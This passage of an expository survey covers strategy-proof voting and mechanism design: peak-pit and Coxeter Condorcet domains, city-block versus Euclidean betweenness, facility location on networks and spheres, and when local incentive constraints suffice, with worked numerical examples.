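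Roy and Sadhukhan study rules that may choose by lottery. Such a rule is strategy-proof if, for every alternative x, no voter can lie to raise the probability of an outcome they like at least as much as x. Every two neighbouring peaks must also be linked in the sense of Chatterji, Sanver and Sen, meaning that the domain contains two rankings that have these peaks as their top two alternatives, in opposite orders, and are otherwise identical.

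On these domains, a lottery rule is unanimous and strategy-proof exactly when it uses fixed probabilities to choose among Moulin's strategy-proof min–max rules whose constants are each a possible peak. For instance, a committee could toss a coin to decide whether to pick the leftmost or the median peak.

The theorem covers single-peaked and single-crossing preferences, Grandmont's intermediate preferences, and preferences that are single-peaked on a tree if all the peaks are on one path. It also covers preferences with a worst point. For these preferences, the only possible peaks are the two ends of the line, so only an end can win, as in the factory example.

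As with Nehring and Puppe's rich domains, 20 single-peaked rankings can be enough on the scale from 0 to 10.

### Peak-pit domains and their generalization

A *peak-pit* domain is a Condorcet domain in which every three alternatives include one that is never ranked first among the three or one that is never ranked last among them. Single-peaked and single-crossing domains are peak-pit. A domain is *connected* if we can get from any of its rankings to any other by repeatedly swapping adjacent alternatives without leaving the domain.

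With three alternatives a, b and c, if a is never ranked second, the largest possible domain is {abc, acb, bca, cba}. This domain is not connected, because getting from acb to bca by adjacent swaps would put a in second place. If some alternative is never first, or never last, the four remaining rankings are connected and can be listed so that each differs from the next by one adjacent swap.

Puppe and Slinko conjectured that, for any number of alternatives, a maximal Condorcet domain is peak-pit exactly when it is connected. Li (2025) proved this in *Equivalence of Connected and Peak-Pit Maximal Condorcet Domains*. Li also showed that any two rankings in such a domain are joined by a path within it that swaps no pair of alternatives more than once. According to earlier work that Li describes, this makes strategy-proofness easier to check, because it is enough to show that no one gains from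 a lie that swaps two adjacent alternatives.

Single-peaked domains on a line are the only maximal Condorcet domains that are connected, contain some ranking and its reverse, and put every alternative first in some ranking.

*Coxeter Condorcet Domains* (Gao and Peng, 2026) extends the theory beyond rankings. The rankings of m alternatives correspond to permutations, which form a group generated by reflections, one for each pair of alternatives. A finite *Coxeter group* is any finite group generated by reflections, such as the symmetries of a cube. The general theory replaces the question of whether a is ranked above b with the question of which side of a reflection's mirror a point lies on.

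Gao and Peng prove that it is still true in this setting that closed Condorcet domains have median graphs and that a maximal domain is connected exactly when it is peak-pit. Their proof of the second result simplifies Li's and uses a one-to-one correspondence between closed Condorcet domains and certain orders on the comparisons. This correspondence is new even for ordinary rankings.

They also have a result about ties, which matters when the number of voters is even. Suppose a closed Condorcet domain is connected, and every ranking in it belongs to at least one voter. If we break ties in any way that produces a ranking, that ranking is in the domain.

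### A topological condition

Fang (2026), in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, represents preferences geometrically without using betweenness. Fang excludes the ranking in which all alternatives tie. With three alternatives, the six strict rankings are arcs of a circle, and the six rankings with one tie are the points where neighbouring arcs meet. For example, [ab]c, in which a and b tie above c, is the point between abc and bac. With more alternatives, the rankings form a sphere of higher dimension.

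Fang considers rules that turn voters' rankings into a group ranking from the same domain. The rules must be anonymous and return any ranking that all voters share. If voters replace some strict comparisons with ties, the group ranking can lose strict comparisons but cannot gain or reverse any.

Such a rule can exist only if every connected piece of the domain is *contractible*, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. The full circle is not contractible because of its hole, so no such rule exists for all rankings of three alternatives. Single-peaked domains are contractible, and Fang constructs a rule for those with three alternatives.

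The condition is necessary, but Fang leaves open whether it is sufficient. It also does not rule out Condorcet cycles. The domain of abc, bca and cab consists of three separate pieces, each contractible. On this domain, a rule that returns whichever reported ranking comes first in a fixed list meets all of Fang's requirements, but majority voting can produce a cycle.

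## Distance-based betweenness and Euclidean preferences

Distances between alternatives also define a betweenness relation. If d(x, y) is the distance from x to y, then y lies between x and z when

d(x, y) + d(y, z) = d(x, z),

so that passing through y on the way from x to z does not lengthen the trip. This *metric betweenness* agrees with the usual order on a line, with shortest paths in a graph, and with betweenness of rankings if we count the pairs on which two rankings disagree. In the plane, there are several natural ways to measure distance, and they lead to very different voting rules.

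### City blocks and straight lines

*City-block distance* adds up the differences in each coordinate, as if people could walk only along streets that run north–south or east–west. The distance from (0, 0) to (4, 1) is 4 + 1 = 5. Passing through y on the way from x to z adds no distance if each coordinate of y lies between the corresponding coordinates of x and z; otherwise the walker has to double back. The interval [x, z] is therefore the whole rectangle with x and z at opposite corners, as on a grid of whole numbers. With ordinary straight-line distance, every detour makes the trip longer, so [x, z] is the segment from x to z.

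Suppose three voters have peaks at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 3). The city-block median takes the middle value of each coordinate, which gives (1, 1). Its distances from the three peaks are 2, 3 and 2. The distances between the peaks are 5 = 2 + 3, 4 = 2 + 2 and 5 = 3 + 2, so (1, 1) lies between each pair of peaks.

With straight-line distance, a median would have to lie on all three sides of the triangle formed by the peaks, and no point does. For example, (1, 1) is not between (0, 0) and (4, 1), because the path through it is about 4.41 units long, while the direct path is about 4.12.

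Majority voting on properties fails here too. The half-spaces for straight-line betweenness include all half-planes. Each side of the triangle lies on the boundary of a half-plane that contains two of the peaks but not the triangle's interior. Each of these three half-planes wins by two votes to one, but no point belongs to all three.

City-block medians depend on the choice of axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives x + y and y − x as the coordinates. The sums for the three peaks are 0, 5 and 4, and the differences are 0, −3 and 2. The middle values are 4 and 0, so the median is now (2, 2) in the original coordinates. A group using such medians must first agree on what the separate issues are.

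### A separate rule for each coordinate

In *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, Border and Jordan (1981) let voters choose any point in a Euclidean space. They assume that preferences are separable across coordinates, such as taxes and spending, and *star-shaped*, meaning that alternatives get worse along every straight line away from the peak.

Star-shaped preferences are single-peaked for straight-line betweenness, and Savaglio and Vannucci classify Border and Jordan's work under that betweenness. But the preferences Border and Jordan study are also separable, which makes them single-peaked for city-block betweenness, as on a grid.

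Border and Jordan prove that a unanimous rule is strategy-proof on this domain exactly when it applies a separate unanimous, strategy-proof rule to each coordinate. Each of these coordinate rules is one of Moulin's rules for a line. Unlike Moulin, Border and Jordan do not assume that the rule is tops-only, because that property follows from unanimity and strategy-proofness.

One of their examples of a rule for a single coordinate comes from the consortium that produced Iran's oil. Under a procedure adopted in 1954, each member company named a level for total annual output, and its vote was weighted by its fixed share of the total. The consortium chose the highest level for which companies with at least 70% of the shares had named that level or a higher one.

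Separate rules are strategy-proof because a voter's ballot on taxes affects only taxes, and a voter with separable preferences has the same ideal tax level whatever the level of spending. To prove the converse, Border and Jordan use voters who care almost entirely about one coordinate. If misreporting their ideal spending level could bring taxes closer to their ideal, voters who hardly care about spending would misreport it.

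This result already holds when the domain contains only preferences with utility

−a₁(x₁ − p₁)² − a₂(x₂ − p₂)²,

or its equivalent in more dimensions, where p is the peak and the weights a₁ and a₂ are positive. The curves that join equally good points are then ellipses with axes parallel to the coordinate axes.

If the ellipses may also tilt, even slightly, only dictatorships remain. A tilt creates a reason to lie. For example, suppose voter 1 decides the tax and voter 2 decides spending. Voter 1's peak is a tax of 4 and spending of 4, but each extra unit of spending lowers their preferred tax by 0.1. Voter 2's peak is a tax of 3 and spending of 6, and they judge outcomes by straight-line distance.

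If voter 2 is honest, spending is 6 and voter 1's preferred tax is 3.8. A strategy-proof rule has to choose this tax, because voter 1 could get it anyway by reporting a separable preference with a peak tax of 3.8. The outcome is then 0.8 away from voter 2's peak. If voter 2 reports spending of 6.1 instead, the tax falls to 3.79 and the distance to about 0.796, so voter 2 gains by exaggerating slightly.

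A tilted ellipse lines up with the coordinate axes if we rotate them to match, so each of these preferences is separable for *some* choice of issues. Border and Jordan leave open whether dictatorship arises because voters divide up the issues differently from each other, or because the rule has to work however they divide them.

### Feasible regions that are not rectangles

Border and Jordan's theorem requires every point to be a possible outcome, and they call limits on the possible outcomes the most obvious open problem. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998) solve part of it by letting the alternatives form any closed and bounded region with the full dimension of the space. The strategy-proof rules still apply a version of Moulin's rules to each coordinate, but they must also satisfy the intersection property, which keeps the outcome inside the region.

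For example, suppose a town can spend at most 10 units in total on roads and schools. With an odd number of voters, the median amounts for roads and schools, a and b, never add up to more than 10. A majority wants at least a for roads, and a majority wants at least b for schools. Some voter belongs to both majorities, and that voter's peak is within the limit, so a + b is at most 10.

With a third service, parks, the medians can exceed the limit. If three voters have peaks (5, 5, 0), (5, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5), the median for each service is 5, for a total of 15. The town could instead choose the smallest amount any voter wants for each service. This rule is strategy-proof and always stays within the limit, but here it would spend nothing.

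### Zhou's theorem and two meanings of "convex"

Economists usually call a preference convex if every upper contour set (the alternatives at least as good as a given one) contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Zhou (1991) shows in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* that if voters may have any continuous convex preference and the decision has more than one dimension, every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial.

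So in the plane, convexity seems to allow a separate median for each coordinate in one theorem but only dictatorships in another because the two theorems use different betweenness relations. With city-block distance, every point in a rectangle lies between two opposite corners, whereas with straight-line distance only the points on the segment joining them do. If more points lie between the peak and a point z, a single-peaked voter has to rank more points above z. City-block betweenness therefore allows fewer preferences, so fewer voters can have a reason to lie.

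Consider a council member whose peak is a tax of 5 and spending of 5, and who mainly wants the two to match. Let x and y be the differences from these levels, and let the member's utility be

−(x² − 1.5xy + y²).

This preference is convex in the usual sense. A tax of 9 and spending of 9 gives a utility of −8, and a tax of 9 and spending of 5 gives −16. The second outcome is in the rectangle between the peak and the first outcome, so a voter with single-peaked preferences for city-block distance would have to prefer it to the first. The second outcome is not on the straight segment between the peak and the first, so Zhou's domain includes this council member.

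We can see why Zhou's domain leads to dictatorship by looking at a voter's options, the outcomes the voter can bring about when the other ballots are fixed. Suppose a rule is tops-only and every point of the plane can win. Then, by an argument like the one for lattices, the outcome when the voter is honest must lie between the voter's peak and any other option, that is, on the segment joining them.

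Suppose a voter has two different options, a and b, and their peak x is not on the line through a and b. The honest outcome must be on the segment from x to a and on the segment from x to b. These segments meet only at x, so x must be an option too. This is true for every x off the line. Repeating the argument with one of these new options in place of b shows that the points on the line are also options. Each voter therefore has either one option or all of them, as in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, so voters cannot share power.

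Under city-block betweenness, a voter's options can form a rectangle, because the point of the rectangle nearest the voter's peak lies between the peak and every other point in the rectangle.

Ordinary convexity still helps if the possible outcomes form a line. If the council decides in advance that spending must equal the tax level, a voter with strictly convex preferences over the plane has single-peaked preferences over the outcomes on that line. The council can then choose the median of the voters' favourite points on the line.

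Without convexity, even that is impossible. Moreno's *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for pure public goods economies when preferences are monotonic* considers how to divide a budget among public goods such as education, transport and police. Preferences only have to be continuous and increasing in each good. If a strategy-proof rule has three or more possible outcomes that are not dominated by others, it is dictatorial whenever all voters' preferences are strictly increasing.

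### Euclidean preferences on a line

A voter with *Euclidean preferences* prefers whichever alternative is closer to their peak in straight-line distance, so the peak determines the whole preference. In the plane, the points a voter likes equally form a circle around the peak.

On a line, Euclidean preferences are the symmetric single-peaked ones, a smaller domain that allows more strategy-proof rules. Massó and Moreno de Barreda give an example of such an additional rule with one voter and the alternatives from 0 to 1. The outcome is 1/4 if the voter's peak is at most 1/2, and 3/4 otherwise. A voter with symmetric preferences always gets the nearer of the two outcomes and so has no reason to lie. But a voter with asymmetric preferences might have a peak at 3/8 and still prefer 3/4 to 1/4, and would then gain by reporting 7/8.

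The same idea works for groups. Suppose our committee, with peaks at 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, must place a fire station on a road that is 10 kilometres long. A nature reserve covers the road between kilometres 2 and 6, so the station cannot go there. The committee takes the median peak and, if it falls inside the reserve, moves to the nearer edge. The median is 3, so the station goes to kilometre 2. The voter at 3 cannot do better by lying:

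| Report by the voter at 3 | Median | Station | Distance from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 (honest) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 or more | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The rule is discontinuous because the station jumps from 2 to 6 as the median passes 4. The jump must be at the midpoint of the gap, where a voter is indifferent between the two edges. If the jump were at 5, a lone voter with a peak at 4.5 would get 2 but prefer 6, and could get 6 by reporting a peak of 6.

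Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove that all strategy-proof rules for symmetric preferences have this form. To build such a rule, they start with one of Moulin's rules, which need not be anonymous, and add gaps that do not overlap and contain none of the rule's fixed ballots. If Moulin's rule picks the midpoint of a gap, the new rule may choose either edge, but moving a peak to the right must never switch the outcome from the right edge to the left one.

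One of these rules is majority voting between the two ends of the line, with a single gap covering everything between them. With symmetric preferences, this rule is tops-only because a voter's peak determines which end they prefer. Groups cannot manipulate any of the rules with gaps either.

Massó and Moreno de Barreda stress that such rules are useful when some locations are not feasible. But if every point must be a possible outcome, restricting preferences to symmetric ones allows no additional strategy-proof rules. Border and Jordan had already shown that the unanimous, strategy-proof rules on a line are the same for symmetric preferences as for all single-peaked preferences.

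### Euclidean preferences in the plane

In the plane, Euclidean preferences allow additional strategy-proof rules even if every point can win. Their indifference curves are circles, so the preferences are separable in any rotated coordinates. A group can therefore use the medians of the peaks along any fixed pair of perpendicular axes. For the peaks (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 3), the original axes give (1, 1), and axes rotated by 45 degrees give (2, 2).

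Border and Jordan also give a rule for two voters that does not treat the coordinates separately, whichever axes we use. Voter 1's peak is the tip of a wedge, and the outcome is the point in the wedge closest to voter 2's peak. For example, suppose the wedge covers all directions from east to north-east. If the peaks are (0, 0) and (1, 3), the outcome is (2, 2). If voter 2's peak moves to (1, 5), the outcome is (3, 3), so changing one coordinate of voter 2's peak changes both coordinates of the outcome.

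Voter 2 always gets the best point in the wedge. Voter 1 can move the wedge by lying, but doing so never brings the outcome closer to their own peak. If voters may give the two coordinates different weights, Border and Jordan's theorem applies again, and this rule is no longer strategy-proof.

Strategy-proof rules can still be inefficient with Euclidean preferences. Suppose voter 1 decides the first coordinate and voter 2 the second, and their peaks are (0, 0) and (4, 4). The outcome is (0, 4), which is at a distance of 4 from each peak, but (2, 2) is only about 2.8 from each. In three dimensions, even majority voting can be inefficient. The majority outcome for the three residents with peaks 110, 101 and 011 is (1, 1, 1), but if any point in space could be chosen, all three would prefer (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which is closer to each of their peaks.

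### Cycles in road networks

Restricting voters to distance-based preferences does not always make good rules possible. In *Strategy-proof Location on a Network*, Schummer and Vohra (2001) let a group choose any point along the roads of a network. Voters prefer points closer to their peak, measured by the shortest route. They look for strategy-proof rules under which every point can win.

If the network is a tree, such a rule acts like one of Moulin's rules on each path, and these rules must agree wherever two paths overlap. Allowing asymmetric single-peaked preferences does not change the result, so the rules for trees are the same as Danilov's iterated medians.

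If the network is a single cycle, only dictatorships are left. One of their examples is a group choosing a time of day for a meeting, since the hours form a circle. The proof starts with short stretches of the cycle, where the rule again has to act like one of Moulin's. Neighbouring stretches overlap all the way around, so no stretch can contain a fixed ballot, and the outcome is always some voter's peak.

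Now let three voters have peaks at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock on a 12-hour dial, and suppose that voter 1's choice, 12, wins.

1. Move voter 1's peak toward 8 in small steps. The outcome must follow it. If it jumped to another voter's peak, voter 1 would gain by reporting their previous peak, which is closer.
2. Once voter 1 is close to voter 3, move voter 2's peak from 4 to a point between them. Voter 1 must still win. Otherwise the outcome would be closer to 4 than before, and a voter whose true peak is at 4 would gain by making this false report.
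3. All three voters are now on a short stretch, and voter 1 wins although both of the others are on the same side. The same argument in the other direction shows that voter 1 also wins when both are on the other side.

Voter 1 is therefore a dictator on every short stretch, and Schummer and Vohra extend this to the whole cycle and to any number of voters. Nehring and Puppe also proved dictatorship on the 6-cycle, but their proof needed a rich domain, and distance-based preferences do not form one. *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms on Discrete Trees* (2021) notes that later work extended Schummer and Vohra's analysis to cycles made up of separate points.

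When only part of a network contains cycles, one voter is a dictator on all the cycles and the roads between them. Schummer and Vohra compare this to a city with ring roads and branches that lead to suburbs. If the dictator's peak is in the city, that peak is the outcome. If it is in a suburb, the other voters may influence the outcome, but the outcome must be on the route from the dictator's peak to the city.

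### Choosing a point on a curved surface

On a circle, straight-line distance and distance along the circle rank points the same way, so Schummer and Vohra's theorem also applies to voters with Euclidean preferences who must choose a point on a circle. In 2015, Swarnendu Chatterjee, Hans Peters and Ton Storcken proved that efficient rules on a sphere must be dictatorial if they satisfy stronger versions of strategy-proofness, and asked whether strategy-proofness itself is enough.

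In September 2026, Chen and Wang proved in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* that they must be, and that assuming unanimity instead of efficiency is enough. Their theorem covers the entire surface of any closed, bounded and *strictly convex* body in two or more dimensions. Strictly convex means that the segment between any two points of the body runs through its interior, so the surface has no flat parts. The surface may have corners, and the rule need not be continuous.

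The theorem assumes that each voter has a direction and wants the outcome as far as possible in that direction. On a sphere, this is the same as wanting the outcome to be close to a particular point, but this equivalence fails on an egg-shaped surface. The theorem therefore does not cover voters on such a surface who judge outcomes by distance.

With two voters, the proof again fixes one voter's report and looks at the other's options, which are the outcomes that voter can obtain. Let C be the ordinary convex hull of voter 1's options. The extreme points of C, including any corners, are all options, so they lie on the surface of the body. Chen and Wang show that C cannot have flat faces or edges. This excludes, for example, half of a ball, which is flat where it was cut. Only a single point and the entire body meet both conditions. If C is a single point, unanimity implies that the point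 is voter 2's peak. If C is the entire body, voter 1 always gets their own peak. Voter 2's incentives prevent a rule from switching between the two cases, so the same voter always gets their peak.

If the group may also choose points inside the body, it can take the average of the voters' peaks. This is strategy-proof for voters who care only about a direction. A voter's report affects only their own term in the average, and an honest report already puts that term as far as possible in the direction they want. Voters could manipulate the average of numbers on a line by exaggerating, but here every peak is already on the edge of the body.

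However, averaging fails if voters judge points inside the body by distance. Take a disc of radius 1 and two voters with peaks at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), about 0.71 from voter 1's peak. If voter 1 reports the point on the edge at about (0.89, −0.45), the outcome is only about 0.62 away. An odd number of such voters could use the median of each coordinate. By the argument about two majorities, some voter's peak is at least as far from the centre as the median in both coordinates. That peak is in the disc, so the median is too.

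## Convex sets of types in mechanism design

In voting theory, convexity usually describes sets of alternatives. Economists who design auctions, prices and contracts more often assume that the set of participants' possible types is convex. A *type* is a participant's private information about their preferences, such as how much each outcome is worth to them.

A *mechanism* maps participants' reported types to an outcome, possibly a lottery, and sometimes also to payments. With everyone else's reports fixed, an *incentive constraint* for one participant requires that a particular type not gain by reporting another. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if it satisfies all such constraints. A voting rule is strategy-proof if this holds for every voter, whatever the others report.

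When a mechanism uses payments, economists usually assume *quasi-linear* utility, meaning that a participant's utility is how much they value the outcome minus what they pay. An extra euro then matters equally to every type.

If there are infinitely many types, there can be infinitely many incentive constraints. Designers therefore often check only the *local* ones, which cover misreports close to an agent's true type.

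### From small lies to large ones

Suppose a sports club sells court time, and a customer's type t, between 0 and 10, is how much they value each hour in euros. Types below 4 get nothing and pay nothing, types from 4 up to 7 get one hour for €4, and types of 7 or more get two hours for €11.

A customer of type 2 would not gain by claiming to be an 8, as we can see by splitting the change into two steps. The first hour costs €4, which is worth paying only for types of at least 4. The second costs another €7, which is worth paying only for types of at least 7. A customer of type 2 is below both thresholds, and would lose €2 on the first hour and €5 on the second.

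Carroll (2012), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, applies the same reasoning to types with many dimensions. A type is now a list of values, one for each of finitely many outcomes, so the expected value of a lottery is linear in the type. A convex set of types contains the line segment between any two of its types u and v. We choose successive types u₀ = u, u₁, …, uᵣ = v along this segment, close enough together that neither of two neighbors gains by imitating the other. Let Dₖ(t) be how much better off type t is with the outcome and payment for uₖ than with those for uₖ₊₁.

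1. By the local constraints, Dₖ is at least 0 at uₖ and at most 0 at uₖ₊₁.
2. Dₖ changes at a constant rate along the segment, so it never rises on the way from u to v. Since u comes no later than uₖ, Dₖ(u) is also at least 0.
3. Adding these inequalities for all k shows that type u does at least as well by being honest as by reporting v.

On a convex set of such types, the local constraints therefore imply all the others.

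The local constraints must apply in both directions. Each type needs a neighbourhood in which it does not gain by imitating the others and they do not gain by imitating it. Carroll shows why with a mechanism that gives each person whichever of x and y they like less, and gives y to anyone who is indifferent. Someone who prefers y gets x, and so does everyone with similar enough values, so imitating them does not help. But people who only just prefer y would gain by claiming to be indifferent. A one-way definition does not rule out these gains, because each type's neighbourhood can be smaller the closer the type is to indifference.

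### What a gap does

Now suppose the club has no customers with types between 3 and 6. It gives everyone one hour, which is free for types up to 3 and costs €5 for types of 6 or more. Nobody gains from a small lie, because customers with similar types pay the same. But every customer in the upper group would save €5 by claiming to be in the lower one. If the types had no gap, the price would have to jump somewhere, and a customer just above the jump would gain from a small lie.

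The set of single-peaked preferences can also fail to be convex. Suppose voters report how much they value tax rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Voter A's values are 10, 2 and 0, and voter B's are 0, 2 and 10. Both are single-peaked, but their average, 5, 2 and 5, is not.

Carroll uses this gap to construct a mechanism. In our example, it tosses a coin between 10% and 50% for voters who prefer the coin toss to 30% and also prefer 10% to 30%, and picks 30% for everyone else. Voter B gets 30%, worth 2, but could get the coin toss, worth 5, by claiming to be A. No small lie helps B, because every voter with similar values also gets 30%. Any gradual change from B's values to A's that keeps them single-peaked passes through voters who like 30% at least as much as the coin toss, and those voters have no reason to lie.

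If voters submit only single-peaked rankings, however, Carroll proves that the local constraints are sufficient. A local lie now swaps two alternatives that are adjacent in the ranking. The mechanism must treat voters with the same ranking alike, so it cannot distinguish A from a voter with values 10, 9 and 0, who prefers 30% to the coin toss. To compare A with a voter who has B's ranking, we can choose any values that fit this ranking, such as 0, 9 and 10. No weighted average of these values and A's puts 30% below both other rates, so the segment argument works again.

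Local constraints are also sufficient when voters may have any ranking. On single-crossing domains, they are sufficient if each ranking differs from the next by one adjacent swap, but can be insufficient if consecutive rankings differ by more. In Carroll's counterexample, the last of four alternatives moves to the top between one ranking and the next.

Some researchers have looked for voting rules that voters could manipulate only with a great deal of computation. These results limit how much protection that approach can offer. If a rule is not strategy-proof on one of these domains, some voter can sometimes gain just by swapping two adjacent alternatives in their reported ranking. With m alternatives, there are at most m−1 such swaps, so if the outcome is easy to compute, the voter can easily find this manipulation by trying each one.

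### Convex choice

The segment argument uses linearity only to ensure that types do not switch back and forth between two options along a line. In *Convex Choice*, Kartik and Kleiner (2024) turn this no-switching property into a condition on preferences. Types are points in a convex set, and each coordinate may represent a meaningful attribute, such as ability or ideology. Preferences have *convex choice* if, for every finite menu and every option on it, the types that strictly prefer that option to all the others form a convex set. Checking menus of two options is enough, because the intersection of convex sets is convex.

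If no type is ever indifferent, this is Grandmont's idea of intermediate preferences applied to types: a type on the segment between two others has a ranking between theirs. The rankings along any segment are therefore single-crossing.

Ties require a slightly stronger condition. If one type strictly prefers a to b, and another likes a at least as much as b, then every type strictly between them must strictly prefer a. Kartik and Kleiner prove that this condition holds exactly when, on every line segment of types, every mechanism that satisfies the local constraints is incentive compatible.

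To see why the condition is sufficient when there are no ties, suppose that three successive types on a segment have different outcomes and that none gains by imitating a neighbour. If type 1 preferred type 3's outcome to its own, it would also prefer type 3's outcome to type 2's. Type 3 has the same preference. By convex choice, type 2 would then prefer type 3's outcome to its own, which contradicts a local constraint. Repeating this argument covers the whole segment.

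If convex choice fails, local incentive constraints may not be enough to ensure incentive compatibility. Suppose types range from 0 to 1, and only those strictly between 1/3 and 2/3 prefer b to a. A mechanism can give a to types up to 1/3 and b to all the others. No type gains from a small lie, but types above 2/3 would gain by reporting 0, which gets them a.

The theorem covers cases that Carroll's does not. Suppose a type is an ideal point between 0 and 1, the outcomes are lotteries over 0, ½ and 1, and utility is minus the expected distance from the ideal point. Types 0 and 1 have the values (0, −½, −1) and (−1, −½, 0), whose average is (−½, −½, −½). But type ½ has the values (−½, 0, −½), so the lists of values do not form a convex set. Kartik and Kleiner show that rescaling the values cannot make the set convex. The set of ideal points is convex, however, and these preferences have convex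 choice.

Local constraints can be sufficient under a weaker condition if we consider the whole set of types instead of each segment. Suppose the types fill a disc, with those in a smaller central disc preferring b and those in the surrounding ring preferring a. The ring is not convex, but it is connected. If a mechanism gave a to some types in the ring and b to others, a type at the border between these two groups would have a reason to lie. Local constraints are therefore sufficient on the whole disc, though not on a segment that crosses the centre. Kartik and Kleiner still consider segments more useful, because a designer can then compare two types by looking only at the types between them, instead of at every path that joins them.

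Convex choice also leads to half-spaces. Apart from details about ties and boundaries, it means that for any two options, a straight cut through the set of types separates those that prefer one from those that prefer the other. When types are ideal points and people judge options by straight-line distance, the cut runs halfway between the two options. This resembles the way properties divide the alternatives in voting by issues, except that here each pair of options divides the types.

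City-block distance does not have this feature. Suppose the options are (0, 0) and (12, 4). A person with ideal point (7, 0) is closer to (0, 0), at a distance of 7 rather than 9, and so is a person with ideal point (3, 8), at a distance of 11 rather than 13. But someone at (5, 4), halfway between them, is closer to (12, 4), at a distance of 7 rather than 9. Kartik and Kleiner show that among preferences based on a norm, a standard way of measuring length, only straight-line distance and its weighted versions divide types by straight cuts, if the options and types share a region of full dimension.

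City-block distance thus lets a group take a median on each coordinate, but it violates convex choice. The two ideas are compatible with different distances because betweenness on alternatives restricts how one voter ranks the options, whereas convex choice restricts how the rankings of different types are related.

Convex choice is a much stronger condition when people choose among lotteries. Suppose that, for every pair of lotteries, a straight cut must separate the types who prefer one from the types who prefer the other. Kartik and Kleiner show that, under some regularity conditions, either preferences then depend only on a single weighted sum of the type's coordinates, or utility can be written as v(a)·θ + w(a), where θ is the type and a the option. Economists often assume this second form already when types have several dimensions.

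### Which outcomes can payments support?

Designers often know which outcome they want for each type and need payments that make it worthwhile for agents to report their types truthfully. An *allocation rule*, which assigns an outcome to each type, is *implementable* if such payments exist.

Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006) study a test called *weak monotonicity* in *Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation*. If a change of type moves the outcome from x to y, the value of y minus the value of x must be at least as large for the new type as for the old one. Every implementable rule passes this test because of two limits on the extra payment for y. The payment must be at least what y adds over x for the old type, or that type would claim to be the new one. It must also be at most what y adds over x for the new type, or that type would claim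 to be the old one.

The test compares only two types at a time, which may not be enough. Suppose there are three types:

| Type | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Assigned outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | a |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | b |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | c |

Each pair of types passes the pairwise test. Between A and B, for example, the outcome changes from a to b, and both types value b at 1 more than a. But A will report truthfully only if a costs at least 1 less than b, B only if b costs at least 1 less than c, and C only if c costs at least 1 less than a, so no payments work for all three. The types' rankings, b-a-c, c-b-a and a-c-b, form a Condorcet cycle. Jean-Charles Rochet showed in 1987 that a rule is implementable exactly when it satisfies *cyclic monotonicity*, a condition on every finite cycle of types.

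Comparing pairs of types is enough to reveal the problem once we add the average of the three types, which lies in the middle of the triangle and values every outcome at 1. If the new type gets a, the rule fails the test for this type and C, because C values a at 1 more than c, while the new type values them equally. If it gets b, the rule fails the test with A, and if it gets c, the rule fails the test with B.

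*Weak monotonicity suffices for truthfulness on convex domains* (Saks and Yu, 2005) proves the general result that every weakly monotone rule that does not use lotteries is implementable if there are finitely many outcomes and the set of types is convex. With infinitely many outcomes, there are counterexamples even on convex sets.

Kartik and Kleiner extend the theorem to any utility function that is continuous in the type and has convex choice, as long as the rule has finitely many outcomes. They build on *Characterizing Implementable Allocation Rules in Multi-dimensional Environments* (Berger, Müller and Naeemi, 2017), which shows that with finitely many outcomes and continuous values, a rule is implementable on a convex set of types exactly when it is implementable on every one-dimensional subset.

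Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2010), in *Monotonicity and Implementability*, prove a converse for rules that may use lotteries. If the set of types has at least two dimensions and is not convex even after we add its boundary points, some weakly monotone rule with finitely many possible lotteries is not implementable. In two dimensions, they prove this by finding a triangle inside the hole and arranging three outcomes around it, much as in the table. They also show that if the set is convex once we add its boundary, every weakly monotone rule with finitely many possible lotteries is implementable.

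In these two results, the probabilities in a lottery may add up to less than 1, so sometimes the rule picks no outcome. If the rule must always pick an outcome, the same test applies after we subtract each type's average value from each of its values.

The converse depends on lotteries, since on some non-convex multidimensional sets, every weakly monotone rule without lotteries is implementable. It also does not apply to one-dimensional sets, where weak monotonicity is always sufficient. The club with no customers between 3 and 6 can therefore find suitable payments for any weakly monotone rule with finitely many outcomes. However, because of the gap, payments that prevent small lies may not prevent larger ones.

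### Local strategy-proofness without payments

Convexity makes incentive constraints easier to check, but it does not ensure that good rules satisfy them. The set of all possible lists of values is convex, yet it allows every ranking, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Carroll's result implies that the theorem still holds if we require only that no voter gains by swapping two adjacent alternatives in their reported ranking. Single-peakedness instead helps by excluding voters who would have a reason to lie.

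Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2026), in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*, call a voting rule *locally strategy-proof* if no voter gains from such a swap when the resulting ranking is also in the domain. They argue that this can be the right requirement in itself, because some voters may be unable to report a ranking far from their true one. They ask when local strategy-proofness still forces unanimous rules to be dictatorial, assuming every alternative is first in some ranking in the domain.

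Gaps between rankings can make local strategy-proofness much weaker than strategy-proofness. One example is the domain of eight rankings that read the cycle a, b, c, d in either direction from any starting point, such as abcd, adcb and bcda. Only dictatorships are unanimous and strategy-proof on this domain. But no two of the rankings differ by a single adjacent swap, so every rule is locally strategy-proof, including anonymous and unanimous ones.

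Panda and colleagues show that local strategy-proofness can force dictatorship only if the domain meets two conditions:

1. Adjacent swaps connect any two rankings without leaving the domain.
2. Start from any ranking and collect all the rankings that swaps can reach without changing the top alternative. One more swap from this group must be able to lead to at least two different new top alternatives.

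The domain of all single-peaked rankings on a line meets the first condition but not the second. On the scale from 0 to 10, a swap that changes a peak of 0 can only move it to 1. The proof uses this to build a non-dictatorial rule in which voter 1's peak wins unless it is 0, in which case voter 2 chooses between 0 and 1. If voter 1's peak is 0, reporting a peak of 1 produces 1, which is no better for voter 1 than either outcome voter 2 could choose.

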